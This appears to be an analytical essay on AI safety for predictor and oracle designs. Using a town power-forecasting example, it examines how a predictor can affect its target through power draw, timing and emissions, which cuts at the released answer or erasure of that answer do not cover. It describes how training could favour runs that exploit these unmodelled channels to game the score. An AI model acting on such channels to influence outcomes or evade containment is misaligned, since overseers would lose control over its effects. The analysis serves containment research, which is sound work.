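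How long a program runs often depends on its input. *Lend Me Your Ear* (Genkin, Nissan and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which researchers recovered secret numbers from a computer by observing only how long it took to calculate with them. The duration of a run also determines when the answer comes out. Suppose the town's operators schedule their reserve generators at six o'clock. A forecast of 100 MW can change the schedule if it arrives at five, but not if it arrives at seven. The variable $A$ equals 100 in both cases, so a model needs another variable for the time of release to distinguish them.

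The main experiments in *Lend Me Your Ear* concern emissions. Genkin and colleagues wrote a test program that alternated between one second of multiplying whole numbers and one second of reading memory. They ran it on six laptops of different makes and models while each laptop recorded through its built-in microphone. In all six recordings, the pattern of frequencies changed whenever the program switched tasks. They also sent one laptop's audio through five popular voice and video applications, which compress sound heavily, and the pattern was still visible at the other end of the call.

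The researchers concluded that the signal was not sound but electromagnetic interference from inside the case, picked up by the laptop's audio circuits. They had measured one laptop simultaneously with its own microphone, an electromagnetic probe and an ordinary external microphone. The first two picked up the alternating pattern, and the external microphone apparently did not. They suspect the interference comes from the processor's voltage regulator, since the signal was strongest close to it.

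The test program shows that the emission varies with the type of work. It can also vary with the data while the program stays the same. In a further experiment, one laptop opened 14 animated news websites in the same browser, 250 times each, and a neural network learned to identify the open site from the audio with 96% accuracy. Conditions were favourable, because the network was trained on recordings from the same laptop, the visits followed a regular pattern, and the microphone was centimetres from the source. Emissions can travel further in special cases. Genkin and colleagues cite work on chips that combine a processor with a radio transmitter, where traces of the processor's activity were detectable up to 10 metres away. These results don't establish how much an observer outside a data centre could detect.

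*Synesthesia* (2018) reports that LCD screens also emit faint sounds that depend on what they are showing, and that nearby microphones, including those in webcams, can record them. Whether the sound is an effect of the town's output depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the output is the number in the computer's memory, the sound is one of its later effects. If the output is the digits on the screen, the sound is something else the screen does at the same time, and an account of how people react to reading the digits will leave it out.

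Programs that share a machine affect each other more directly. They compete for the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) and other internal parts, so one program's activity slightly changes how fast another runs. Genkin and colleagues list many studies that used these tiny delays to work out what another program was doing. Researchers have found similar effects between chips on the same circuit board and between boards that share a power supply. If the town ran its forecaster and its control scheme on one server, a question that needed a lot of computation could slow the control scheme's response before the forecaster produced any output.

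### What people infer from a run

People can also react to seeing the machine run. Suppose the town's operators have noticed that forecasts take longest on days when demand is likely to approach 105 MW. If the computer is still busy at half past five, they may start a reserve generator without waiting for the forecast. A visitor who didn't know the pattern would learn nothing from the same run. Because the effect depends on what the observer already knows, its size can't be determined by measuring the machine alone.

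Direct evidence about predictors is scarce, but *Lend Me Your Ear* contains a small example of a similar effect. In an online shooting game, a player could detect a hidden opponent who had not said or shown anything, because drawing the scene changed the workload of the opponent's computer, which left traces in the opponent's audio.

People sometimes react to a predictor before it computes anything. Mughees and colleagues describe speculative requests to connect data centres to the grid, which can tie up scarce capacity and set off infrastructure planning for projects that nobody builds. The planners are responding to an expectation that machines will run, so a large predictor could have similar effects while still a proposal.

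### Optimisation that used unmodelled physics

So far nothing has selected these effects, but an optimisation process that keeps whatever improves a score may keep any of them that improve it. Suppose training could make the town's forecaster draw an extra 10 MW when it runs. Average demand would rise to 110 MW and would almost always trigger the control scheme by itself, holding the load at 105. Announcing 105 would then incur no penalty. This remains true if the designers score the forecaster against the load that would have followed an announcement of 100, because the forecaster now influences the load through the power it draws rather than through its announcement.

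In two well-known experiments, optimisation produced circuits that relied on physical influences the designers had not planned for. Both experiments used a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes and repeats. The candidates were built on real hardware and scored by electrical measurements instead of a simulation.

The first example is the circuit in Thompson's (1996) *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of a reconfigurable chip, whose logic cells can be rewired by changing the contents of a memory. 1,800 bits described this corner's configuration. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz (kHz) tone from a 10 kHz tone, and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or external timing component, which an engineer would normally use for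 this task. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones vary.

Each of 50 candidate circuits received five half-second bursts of each tone, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, so useless circuits that just passed the input to the output got some credit. The search could not get past them until Thompson corrected the scoring formula. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit worked without visible errors. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

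Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding them at constant values and checking whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells were needed. Some of those had no connected path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. Holding some of these unconnected cells constant caused stray pulses or a short delay, and holding one particular cell constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

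The circuit's performance also depended on its location on the chip. When Thompson loaded it into a different region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson did not try a second chip in this paper. The circuit worked over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but it made occasional errors when a light bulb warmed the chip to 43°C or open windows cooled it to 23.5°C.

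In the second experiment, the unplanned influences came from outside the device, rather than running between parts of one chip as in Thompson's circuit. *The evolved radio and its implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, at 25 kHz. The search could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, with no capacitors to set the timing. Because transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, the score also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was noise.

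Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The parts did not include an aerial, but the board's printed metal tracks served as one, connected to an open switch that let almost no current through. The laboratory's computers emitted the signals as a side effect of running, and the search produced circuits that used them as an input.

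The circuits also relied on other unlisted parts of the room. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits stopped working when the oscilloscope used to observe them was unplugged, because it had been their electrical path to ground. Some successful oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading such a circuit onto the board made it work with the iron on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. Replacing the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. Bird and Layzell report no test of the radio away from the computers it was picking up.

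These results only partly apply to predictors. The circuits were very small, and the search altered their physical connections, so almost any electrical influence on the output could change the score. Neural network training adjusts numerical weights instead, usually on digital chips designed to keep small changes in voltage or temperature from affecting the results. Neither experiment rewarded an effect on anything outside the device. Training can favour a run for its power draw only if that draw can change the measurement that determines the score. This is possible in the town if the penalty uses the town's metered load and the forecaster's computer is on the same supply.

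## What does setting the output variable do to the computation behind it?

The town's causal model has no variable for the forecaster's computer, so nothing in it causes the announcement $A$. To see what an intervention on $A$ does to the computer, we have to add the computer. Write $C$ for everything it does up to the moment of release, $r(C)$ for the number it arrives at and $w(C)$ for the power it draws, in megawatts. The announcement now has an equation of its own, and the equation for demand gains a term:

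$$A = r(C), \qquad D = 100 + w(C) + \varepsilon.$$

### A machine that computes one number and releases another

Suppose the computer does a long run, which draws 2 MW, and arrives at 105. The intervention $do(A = 100)$ replaces the equation $A = r(C)$ with $A = 100$, which removes the arrow from $C$ to $A$ on the graph. The equation for demand still contains $w(C)$, so demand still averages 102 MW. The altered model describes a computer that calculated 105, using 2 MW, and is connected to a screen that shows 100. The announcement no longer switches on the control scheme, but the extra 2 MW still makes it more likely that demand will switch it on by itself.

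An operator could really do this by typing over the forecast, and the software around LawZero's predictor does something similar whenever it releases a value other than the one $Q$ computed. But when most people ask what would have happened if the forecast had been 100, they probably imagine a computer that arrived at 100 in the ordinary way, perhaps after a shorter run. Graph surgery excludes that reading, because an intervention never changes anything upstream of the variable it sets.

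The path-specific objective also has this feature, so a cut with a default of 100 did not stop the forecaster from benefiting from its own power use.

Under Bengio and colleagues' rule, a release leaves the predictor's probabilities for past events unchanged. This rule alone does not hold the run fixed, because their "past" need only include the training records, the candidate causal models and anything that could have caused a training record. A run that takes place after training could not have caused a training record, so it may count as part of the future. The run stays fixed because the computation comes before the release in the model's causal order.

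### Many runs, one answer

The original diagram of the town leaves out $C$, so $do(A = 100)$ fixes the number but does not specify whether the computer did a short run, a long run, or a long run whose result somebody overwrote.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, studied this problem in medicine and the social sciences. They point out that how we set a variable often matters, although theories of causation usually assume it doesn't if we set exactly one variable directly. They call a manipulation *ambiguous* when the value of the manipulated variable doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

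The example is total cholesterol, which combines LDL and HDL cholesterol. In the hypothetical numbers, LDL tends to cause heart disease and HDL tends to prevent it. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if only one is high. HDL also affects an unrelated illness, called Disease 1. The table gives the probability of each illness, with two versions for heart disease.

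| HDL | LDL | Total | Heart disease, version 1 | Heart disease, version 2 | Disease 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In version 1, a treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium can leave a patient with a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease, depending on whether it raises HDL or LDL. Spirtes and Scheines assume that 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL. The average risk in the population is then about 48%, so the treatment could help or harm. We can't predict which by observing people who already have medium cholesterol, because about 61% of them have heart disease and neither treatment would produce that rate.

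A randomised trial would give a single number for the effect of medium cholesterol, without showing that the number depended on the drug used. Spirtes and Scheines consider that answer misleading. They would instead accept the full range of possible effects, an average based on explicit prior probabilities for the underlying causes, or "can't tell".

The town's engineers could make the same mistake. If they tested the effect of announcing 100 only after short runs, they would find an average load of 100 MW and have no reason to suspect that the load averages 102 MW when the same announcement follows a long run.

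### When the released value is enough

We can now state when the released value alone determines what happens. Let $M$ be the full physical run, including the release, let $O = g(M)$ be the output, and let $Y$ be the target. In the town, $M$ consists of the computation $C$ together with the announcement $A$, and $g$ picks out the announcement. To set $O$ to some value $q$, somebody has to bring about a particular run $m$ with $g(m) = q$. Describing the intervention by $q$ alone is harmless if every such run has the same effect on the target:

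$$g(m) = g(m') \;\Longrightarrow\; P(Y \mid do(M = m)) = P(Y \mid do(M = m')).$$

If all runs with output $q$ share the same distribution of $Y$, we can define $P(Y \mid do(O = q))$ as that distribution. If they don't, there are at least two candidates for $P(Y \mid do(O = q))$, and we can't tell from $q$ alone which is right. This argument relies only on the definition of an intervention, not on a published theorem about predictors. Spirtes and Scheines describe the same property in their own setting, where they call the effect of a manipulation *determinate*. In version 2 of their example, the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is determinate because both ways of reaching a medium level give a risk of 30%.

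In the town, the condition fails when the announcement is 100. If short and long runs were equally common, someone who saw only the load could correctly guess which had occurred about 84% of the time. The condition holds when the announcement is 105, because the scheme then fixes the load at 105 whatever the computer has been doing.

The same condition determines whether a cut at the output is complete. A cut replaces the released value with a default and leaves the computation unchanged. It is complete if all runs that release the default value give the target the same distribution, because then no difference between computations can reach the target after the cut. If two of these runs give different distributions, the difference between their computations still reaches the target. For the load, a default of 105 therefore gives a complete cut, while a default of 100 gives an incomplete one.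 However, a default of 105 also rewards the forecaster for announcing 105.

For the condition to work, $M$ has to range over overwritten runs as well as ordinary ones. Suppose every ordinary forecast of 100 came from a short run and every forecast of 105 from a long one. Any two ordinary runs with the same output would then affect the town in the same way, so the condition would appear to hold. But a cut with a default of 100 would still leave the extra 2 MW in place whenever the computer had worked out 105. The condition compares runs only with each other, so it leaves out idle power and other effects common to every run. A designer who wants to include those effects has to count "the machine is switched off" as one of the runs.

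Whether setting a variable has a determinate effect depends on the chosen target. In version 2 of the cholesterol example, setting the total to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease but not on Disease 1, whose probability is 0.9 or 0.2 depending on the HDL level. Similarly, a predictor's released answer might determine the predictor's effect on next year's election but not on this month's electricity bill. A cut that is complete for the quantity designers use to score the predictor can still miss effects on other quantities.

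Spirtes and Scheines also explain why determinate effects should be rare. In their graph, HDL and LDL each have an arrow to heart disease, so the two ways of reaching a medium total affect heart disease equally only for particular numbers. A standard assumption in causal inference, called faithfulness, rules out such coincidences. By the same reasoning, if a predictor's power supply is connected to its target, we should not expect runs with the same output to have exactly equal effects on the target. Exactly equal effects are more plausible when there is no connection.

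### Matching a coarse model to a detailed one

The condition on $M$, $O$ and $Y$ is a small case of *causal abstraction*, the general problem of determining when a simple causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. This involves working out which details matter far away, and also whether the simple model still correctly predicts the effects of interventions.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, gave an influential definition. Let $\tau$ translate detailed states into coarse ones, and let $\omega$ translate detailed interventions into coarse ones. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed model if, for every allowed intervention $i$,

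$$\tau\big(P^{do(i)}_{\text{detailed}}\big) = P^{do(\omega(i))}_{\text{coarse}}.$$

We get the same result whether we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise, or summarise first and then intervene in the coarse model. The map $\omega$ must also reach every coarse intervention and preserve the order in which one intervention extends another. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations arise when people use a coarse model that is not an exact transformation of the detailed one, as doctors did with total cholesterol.

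One theorem gives a condition under which averages can replace detailed variables. Suppose many detailed causes have linear effects on many detailed outcomes, and we keep only the average cause and the average outcome. This summary is exact if every cause has the same total effect on the outcomes. For example, the average setting of a building's heaters determines its average temperature if each heater adds the same total warmth, wherever it stands. If one heater is next to an open window and so adds less warmth, we need to know which heaters are on.

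Whether a transformation is exact also depends on which interventions are allowed. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without causal loops, we can drop a variable that nobody intervenes on and treat its influence as noise. Suppose the town's forecasting program is fixed and the only allowed intervention is to overwrite the announcement. We can then drop the computation $C$, provided we let the noise in demand be correlated with the noise in the announcement. The output-only diagram is exact, and $do(A = 100)$ has a definite effect, averaged over the program's normal runs. But training changes the program, so it intervenes on $C$. If we also allow that intervention, the diagram is exact only if the released value alone determines the effect on the load.

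Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations are too permissive, partly because the definition compares probability distributions, so a convenient choice of noise can hide a real difference. Suppose one kind of run made the load $100 + \varepsilon$ and another made it $100 - \varepsilon$. If the noise is symmetric, the two loads have the same distribution, even though the runs push the load in opposite directions on any given day. Another reason is that the modeller may choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$, which can conceal differences between interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a coarse model that has lost a causal link but still passes as an exact transformation. The test also becomes weaker as the list of allowed interventions gets shorter, because fewer distributions have to match.

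Beckers and Halpern therefore define a series of stricter notions. Their *abstraction* derives the translation of interventions from the translation of states. *Strong abstraction* also covers every intervention that the translation makes meaningful. *Constructive abstraction* is a special case in which each coarse variable summarises its own group of detailed variables. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) allows one further group that the coarse model ignores. For a predictor, the circuits that hold the answer would form one group, and power, heat and timing would go in the ignored one. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, so a legitimate coarse variable need not correspond to its own separate set of physical parts.

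The closest published condition to the one on $M$, $O$ and $Y$ is the *abstract invariance condition* in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025). It allows two detailed states to share a coarse description only if they have the same downstream effects at the coarse level. It is stricter than the condition above because it covers every variable in the coarse model instead of a single target, and because it requires the effects to agree for each value of the noise. It would therefore reject the runs that produce $100 + \varepsilon$ and $100 - \varepsilon$. Xia and Bareinboim note that people generally assume the condition whenever they use an abstraction, although it is hard to verify without knowing the true detailed model.

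### When the match is only approximate

Beckers and colleagues argue that high-level scientific models are generally only approximate abstractions. To measure the error, they translate the actual result of each detailed intervention into the coarse model's variables, compare it with the coarse model's prediction, and take the largest expected gap. Suppose the town's coarse model predicts a load of 100 MW, plus the usual noise, after an announcement of 100. The prediction is right for short runs and 2 MW too low for long ones, so the error is 2 MW (ignoring the rare cases in which demand alone triggers the scheme).

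The size of the error depends on what we choose to measure. If the town cares only whether the control scheme switches on, the coarse model can treat an announcement of 100 as leaving the scheme off. The model will then be wrong after about one long run in 740 and almost never after a short one. Beckers and colleagues leave this choice to the user, since different researchers care about different features of the same system.

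They also offer an alternative to the worst case, which is to average the error over an *intervention distribution* that gives the probability of each detailed implementation. We usually know something about how an intervention works, for instance that a room's heater has a fan. Someone who sets the room to 70°F therefore does not expect the heater to superheat one corner and freeze the rest to reach that average. If only 1% of the runs that release 100 are long, the error falls from 2 MW in the worst case to 0.02 MW on average.

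Xia and Bareinboim build a similar idea into the coarse model. In their *projected abstractions*, setting a coarse variable means drawing from a distribution over the detailed values it could stand for. In their example, one of two cheap insurance plans leads to an approved claim 90% of the time, and the other only 10%. One company mostly offers the first plan, so a customer with a cheap plan there has a 74% chance of approval. Another company mostly offers the second, and the chance there is 26%. Setting the plan to "cheap" therefore has a usable meaning once we know how each company chooses its plans.

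Training helps determine a predictor's mix of runs. An average based on 1% long runs describes the program the engineers measured, but if long runs improved the score, further training could make them common, and the average error would climb back towards 2 MW. A worst-case bound avoids this problem if it covers all the runs that training could produce. An average is safe to use only if the program is fixed or the designers have some other reason to think that training will not favour the unusual runs.

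### Which actions count as setting the output?

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on when someone has set the output. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows why this assumption matters. Interventions are operations on a mathematical model, whereas people perform actions in the world, so a causal model makes no testable prediction about an action until someone specifies which intervention the action corresponds to.

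The paper uses a dialogue to illustrate the problem. Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, and predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on $A$ as well, and asks him to try again. When he finds an action that changes only $B$, she takes it as confirmation. But she accepted that action as the right intervention only because the result matched her prediction.

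Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an interpretation of actions as interventions becomes circular in this way if it has all of several attractive properties. Under the circular interpretation, any causal model that fits the data collected without intervening also passes every experimental test. They also analyse interpretations that avoid the problem, and suggest that in practice scientists rely on experimental protocols and conventions to limit what counts as a given intervention.

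The same dispute could arise over a predictor. Suppose its designers claim the computer affects the town only through its announcement. An engineer makes the computer do a long run, overwrites the result with 100 MW, and finds that the load averages 102 MW. The designers could object that the engineer had also intervened on the town's demand. If they accept only tests in which demand stays at 100 MW, no experiment can reveal an effect of running the computer. To make the claim testable, they have to say in advance which physical actions count as setting the output, and let the computation vary as it would in use.

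Current safety proposals leave this work undone. Farquhar and colleagues leave the choice of nodes as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues expect to eventually need a formalism that handles abstraction better, but put it outside the scope of their 2026 paper. One symptom they mention is that their framework has no special treatment for variables linked by definition, so it cannot distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds from one in which the arrow runs the other way. If the arrow runs from kilograms to pounds, an intervention could set the mass in pounds to 2 and leave the same object at 70 kilograms. "The released answer is 105" and "these memory cells hold the pattern for 105" could be linked by definition in the same way. An intervention on the answer would then change the memory cells if the arrow ran from the answer to the cells, but not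 if it ran the other way.

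## Can the cut be widened until it covers every effect?

A cut at the released value is incomplete when runs that release the same number can still affect the target differently. Designers could widen the cut to also cover the time of release, then everything that leaves the machine's casing, then the entire run. Each wider cut needs a larger default, because the designers have to specify what happens in place of whatever they remove.

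### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The most literal way to cut a predictor's influence at the released value is to destroy the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a design called the *counterfactual oracle* on this idea. The machine produces an answer $o$ to a question about some quantity $F$. Usually the operators then shut it down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards read the answer. Occasionally, at random, they never see the answer. An automated system keeps it hidden, waits until the true value of $F$ is known, and rewards the machine according to how close it came. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure event, $E$. If $I_E$ is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper score, the reward is

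$$R = I_E \, S(F, o).$$

Only erased answers can earn a reward, so the best answer is $\mathbb E(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. A self-fulfilling forecast has no advantage, because a forecast that nobody reads can't fulfil itself. In the town, for example, a hidden announcement of 105 doesn't switch on the control scheme.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erased predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. For a company that would earn 6 if left alone, the correct erased prediction is 6, but publishing that prediction raises the profit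 to 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for making it.

Erasing one oracle's answer isn't enough if people can get an answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn operators not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle's best answer would then take into account the effects of the second oracle's answer. A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* raises the same problem for groups that build their oracles independently. If each group erases answers on different days, every oracle trains on days when the others' answers are public, and the oracles could learn manipulative predictions from each other.

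*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasure into a model of the world. People in the model always see a blank screen, but no real answers are erased, so real people always see them. The system therefore has to predict how people respond to a blank screen from records in which the screen was never blank. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received the answer to a different question, since that told them as little about this one as a blank screen would.

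### What erasure leaves in the score

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the machine's containment is perfect, so it can affect the world only through its answers. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption when they analyse the design with two causal diagrams. The reward is always zero on days when people read the answer, so the system has no incentive to influence the world. On days when nobody reads it, influence would raise the reward, but the system has no way to exert any.

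Erasing the answer doesn't remove the effects of running the machine. The machine has to run on erased days too, or there would be no answer to score, and it uses power from the town's grid whether or not anyone reads the result. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and only the unread copy affects the reward. A node for the computation would have arrows into both copies.

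Suppose the town's forecaster can reach its answer through a light run, which adds 2 MW to demand, or a heavy run, which adds 12 MW. The designers erase the answer, so no announcement can trigger the control scheme, but demand of 105 MW still can. After a light run, demand averages 102 MW and rarely reaches that threshold, so the best forecast is 102, with an expected penalty of 1. A heavy run raises average demand to 112 MW, which almost always triggers the scheme, so a forecast of 105 has a penalty of 0. Training to reduce the penalty can therefore favour heavy runs, even though nobody reads the scored answers.

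More generally, if $r$ is the run, the lowest expected squared error that any answer can achieve is

$$\min_o \, \mathbb E\big[(F-o)^2 \mid E, r\big] = \operatorname{Var}(F \mid E, r).$$

Erasure stops $F$ from depending on the answer, but not on the run, so squared error favours whichever run makes the target least variable.

Other proper scores can rank runs differently. Armstrong and O'Rourke build scores from a convex function $g$ using the formula $S_g(F,o) = g(o) + (F-o)\,g'(o)$. With $g(o) = o^2$, the score is $F^2$ minus the squared error. They note that the oracle has no influence over $F^2$, so the same answer maximises both this score and negative squared error. That holds within any given run, but a run that changes the load also changes $F^2$. The best expected score under $S_g$ is the square of the average load, which is 10,404 after a light run and 11,025 after a heavy one,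 so the heavy run scores higher because it raises the load. If the control scheme held the load at 95 MW instead of 105, the heavy run would still score better on squared error, but the light run would score better under $S_g$.

Whether training finds the heavy run depends on the method. Ordinary gradient descent on prediction errors treats the recorded load as a fixed number and moves the forecast towards it, so it ignores how the run affects the load. A method that tries whole programs and keeps the best-scoring ones can exploit that effect, much as the evolved circuits exploited stray signals in the laboratory.

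### Moving the boundary outwards

The table lists five places to put the cut, from narrowest to widest.

| What the cut replaces | Default it needs | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released value | A number, or no answer | Responses to what the answer says | Timing, power, heat, emissions |
| The value and its timing | A number and a time of release | Also responses to an early or late answer | Power, heat, emissions |
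| Everything that leaves the casing | All the current, heat, radiation, sound and data that would cross the casing | Also power, heat and emissions from inside | Cooling plant and other equipment outside the casing |
| The whole run | A complete alternative run, or the machine switched off | Everything the run causes between its chosen start and end | Effects of planning the run or owning the machine |
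| The program, wherever it is executed | A replacement for every copy | Also the matching behaviour of copies | Programs that behave alike but don't count as copies |

Bengio and colleagues place their interventions at the released value. The time of release is easy to add, since the default only has to change from "100" to "100 at six o'clock". Timing matters partly because it can carry information. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, restricts the machine to a short list of answers that are known or strongly suspected to be safe. In one example, the designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers. Asking two such machines for half of a ten-bit answer each could be dangerous, because messages that are safe separately may not be safe together. A single machine that can release its five-bit answer at any of 32 distinguishable times has 1,024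 possible outputs, as many as a ten-bit message, so the designers would have to count times as well as answers to enforce the limit.

Releasing every forecast at the same time doesn't make the runs that produce them identical. Software can hold back every forecast until six o'clock, but a computer that finished at ten past five will have used less power than one that worked until just before six.

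The casing is a more natural boundary. Physical influences travel through space, so anything inside a closed casing that affects the outside has to cross its surface. A complete default for the surface would therefore cover every effect that starts inside, but it is hard to know what to include. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), which reviews ways of copying an AI model without permission, defines a side channel as any observable effect that gives information about the model's execution beyond its intended inputs and outputs. There is no fixed list of such effects, so designers who write a separate default for each known channel will miss the ones they haven't discovered.

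It is also hard to separate what leaves the casing from what enters it. The current in a power cable depends on the grid's voltage as well as on the computer, so a recording of yesterday's current may be the wrong default for today's grid. The designers need a rule that gives the current for any voltage the grid might supply, and such a rule is already a small model of the machine. No casing separates the forecaster from the control scheme if they share a server.

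A designer can enlarge the surface to enclose the whole run, including the cooling plant, remote storage and any other equipment the predictor uses. For effects on the outside world, a complete default at that surface is then equivalent to a complete default for the run, because the interior can affect the outside only through the surface. The interior matters separately only if somebody asks about it, for instance how hot one of the predictor's processors will get.

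A physical boundary around a machine does not enclose distant copies of its program. If the neighbouring town uses a copy, both towns do heavy runs on the same days. Replacing one town's run with a default leaves the other's unchanged, because neither run causes the other. The runs are only correlated, so a cut can cover every effect of one run without covering the correlation. That correlation could still influence training if the towns shared a grid, since a change to the program would alter both runs and their combined demand. A cut at the level of the program would have to replace every copy, and somebody would have to decide whether a retrained version that nearly always agrees still counts as a copy.

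### Cutting the forecaster's run

To remove the advantage of heavy runs, the designers can score the forecast against $Y_{\bar r}$, the load that would have followed a default run $\bar r$ with no announcement. If the real run outputs the forecast $a$, the penalty is the expected value of $(a - Y_{\bar r})^2$.

An obvious default is to have the machine switched off. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define how much an AI changes the world relative to this baseline. They give "switched off" a definite physical meaning by sending the start signal along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The baseline is the world in which the gas blocks the signal.

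With the town's computer off, the load averages 100 MW, so the best forecast is 100. The penalty is then 1 whether the real run was light or heavy, so heavy runs no longer have an advantage. But the forecast is now wrong, because the computer did run. After a light run the real load averages 102 MW, so the forecast's expected squared error is $2^2 + 1 = 5$.

Heitzig objected that a forecast for a world in which nobody reads it describes the wrong world once somebody does. The objection is harder to avoid if the cut covers every effect, because the forecast is then for a world in which the machine never ran. People can at least try to ignore a forecast they have read, but they can't have received it unless the machine ran.

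The designers could instead use a standard light run as the default. The load in the comparison world then averages 102 MW, the best forecast is 102, and the expected error in the real town returns to 1.

| The score uses the load after | Best forecast and penalty, light run | Best forecast and penalty, heavy run | Real error of the light-run forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real run, answer erased | 102, penalty 1 | 105, penalty 0 | 1 |
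| No run (machine off) | 100, penalty 1 | 100, penalty 1 | 5 |
| A standard light run | 102, penalty 1 | 102, penalty 1 | 1 |

This default works because it matches what the machine does, but the score doesn't keep the machine to light runs. If it does a heavy run, the load will be 105 and the forecast of 102 will have a squared error of 9. Training could also favour heavier runs for a good reason, such as a more accurate estimate of demand, and the default would then be out of date.

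Using whatever run the program under evaluation performs as the default would not fix this, because a program that did heavy runs would then have a heavy default, and its penalty would fall back to 0. Farquhar and colleagues say a default must be independent of the system's current policy as well as of the action under evaluation, since the standard proofs that training converges don't apply to a default that changes with the policy. The designers would have to update the default themselves from time to time, without letting the score influence the choice.

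"Off" also differs from other defaults in which nothing seems to happen. A machine that shows a blank screen or declines to answer has usually already run. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of impact measures, describes an alternative that compares an AI's action with doing nothing, but a machine that does nothing still draws idle power. Even a machine that fails to start may not stay off. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the gas blocked the signal, people would probably try again. If the town's operators restarted the computer a minute later, the world that was meant to have no run would contain one.

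Erasure has a practical advantage over all these defaults. Operators can destroy an answer after the machine has computed it, and then observe what happens without it. But they can't undo a run, and without a run they have no answer to score, so they have to estimate the load under a different run. After a light run, they can usually subtract 2 MW from the metered load to find what it would have been with the machine off. After a heavy run, this kind of correction gives the wrong figure. The meter reads 105 MW, and replacing the heavy run's 12 MW with a light run's 2 MW gives 95 MW, but the load after a light run would have averaged 102 MW. To get the right figure, the designers need a model of the control scheme and the level of demand before the scheme acted.

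They could avoid some of this modelling by computing the forecast in a distant town while the local computer did a standard light run, which would produce the local load they wanted to compare with the forecast. But the real run would then affect the distant town, so the arrangement would work only if those effects didn't travel back.

### Can the complete run be the output?

If designers make the widest physical choice and count the complete run as the output, the condition for a complete cut holds for any machine and any target, because two different runs never have the same output. But this choice covers everything by definition, so it gives designers no information about what to put in the run's place.

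A default such as "a light run" is too vague, because it describes many possible runs that might affect the target differently. The designers would have to specify one run in full or show that the differences don't matter. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026) illustrates how detailed a full specification can be. It models a computation step by step, so that one can change a single bit at a single step and see whether the result changes. At this level of detail, a machine with a billion bits of memory that takes a billion steps a second has $10^{18}$ variables for every second it runs, not counting voltages or heat. Nobody could write such a default by hand, although in principle one could record or simulate it.

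Somebody also has to decide when the run begins. If the forecaster's run begins at five o'clock, operators who saw it on the schedule at noon may already have arranged extra generation. Because that arrangement is upstream of the run, it stays in place under every default. Moving the beginning back to the decision to schedule the run would cover this effect. Moving it back further would include the purchase of the computers and their connection to the grid. The end of the run is just as uncertain, because the cooling plant keeps working after the answer comes out. Somebody must also decide where the run takes place, which determines whether the cooling plant belongs to it at all. Any of these choices can define a cut, but the laws of physics don't determine which one to use. Armstrong and Levinstein's wire gives the run a definite starting point only because somebody installs it for that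 purpose.

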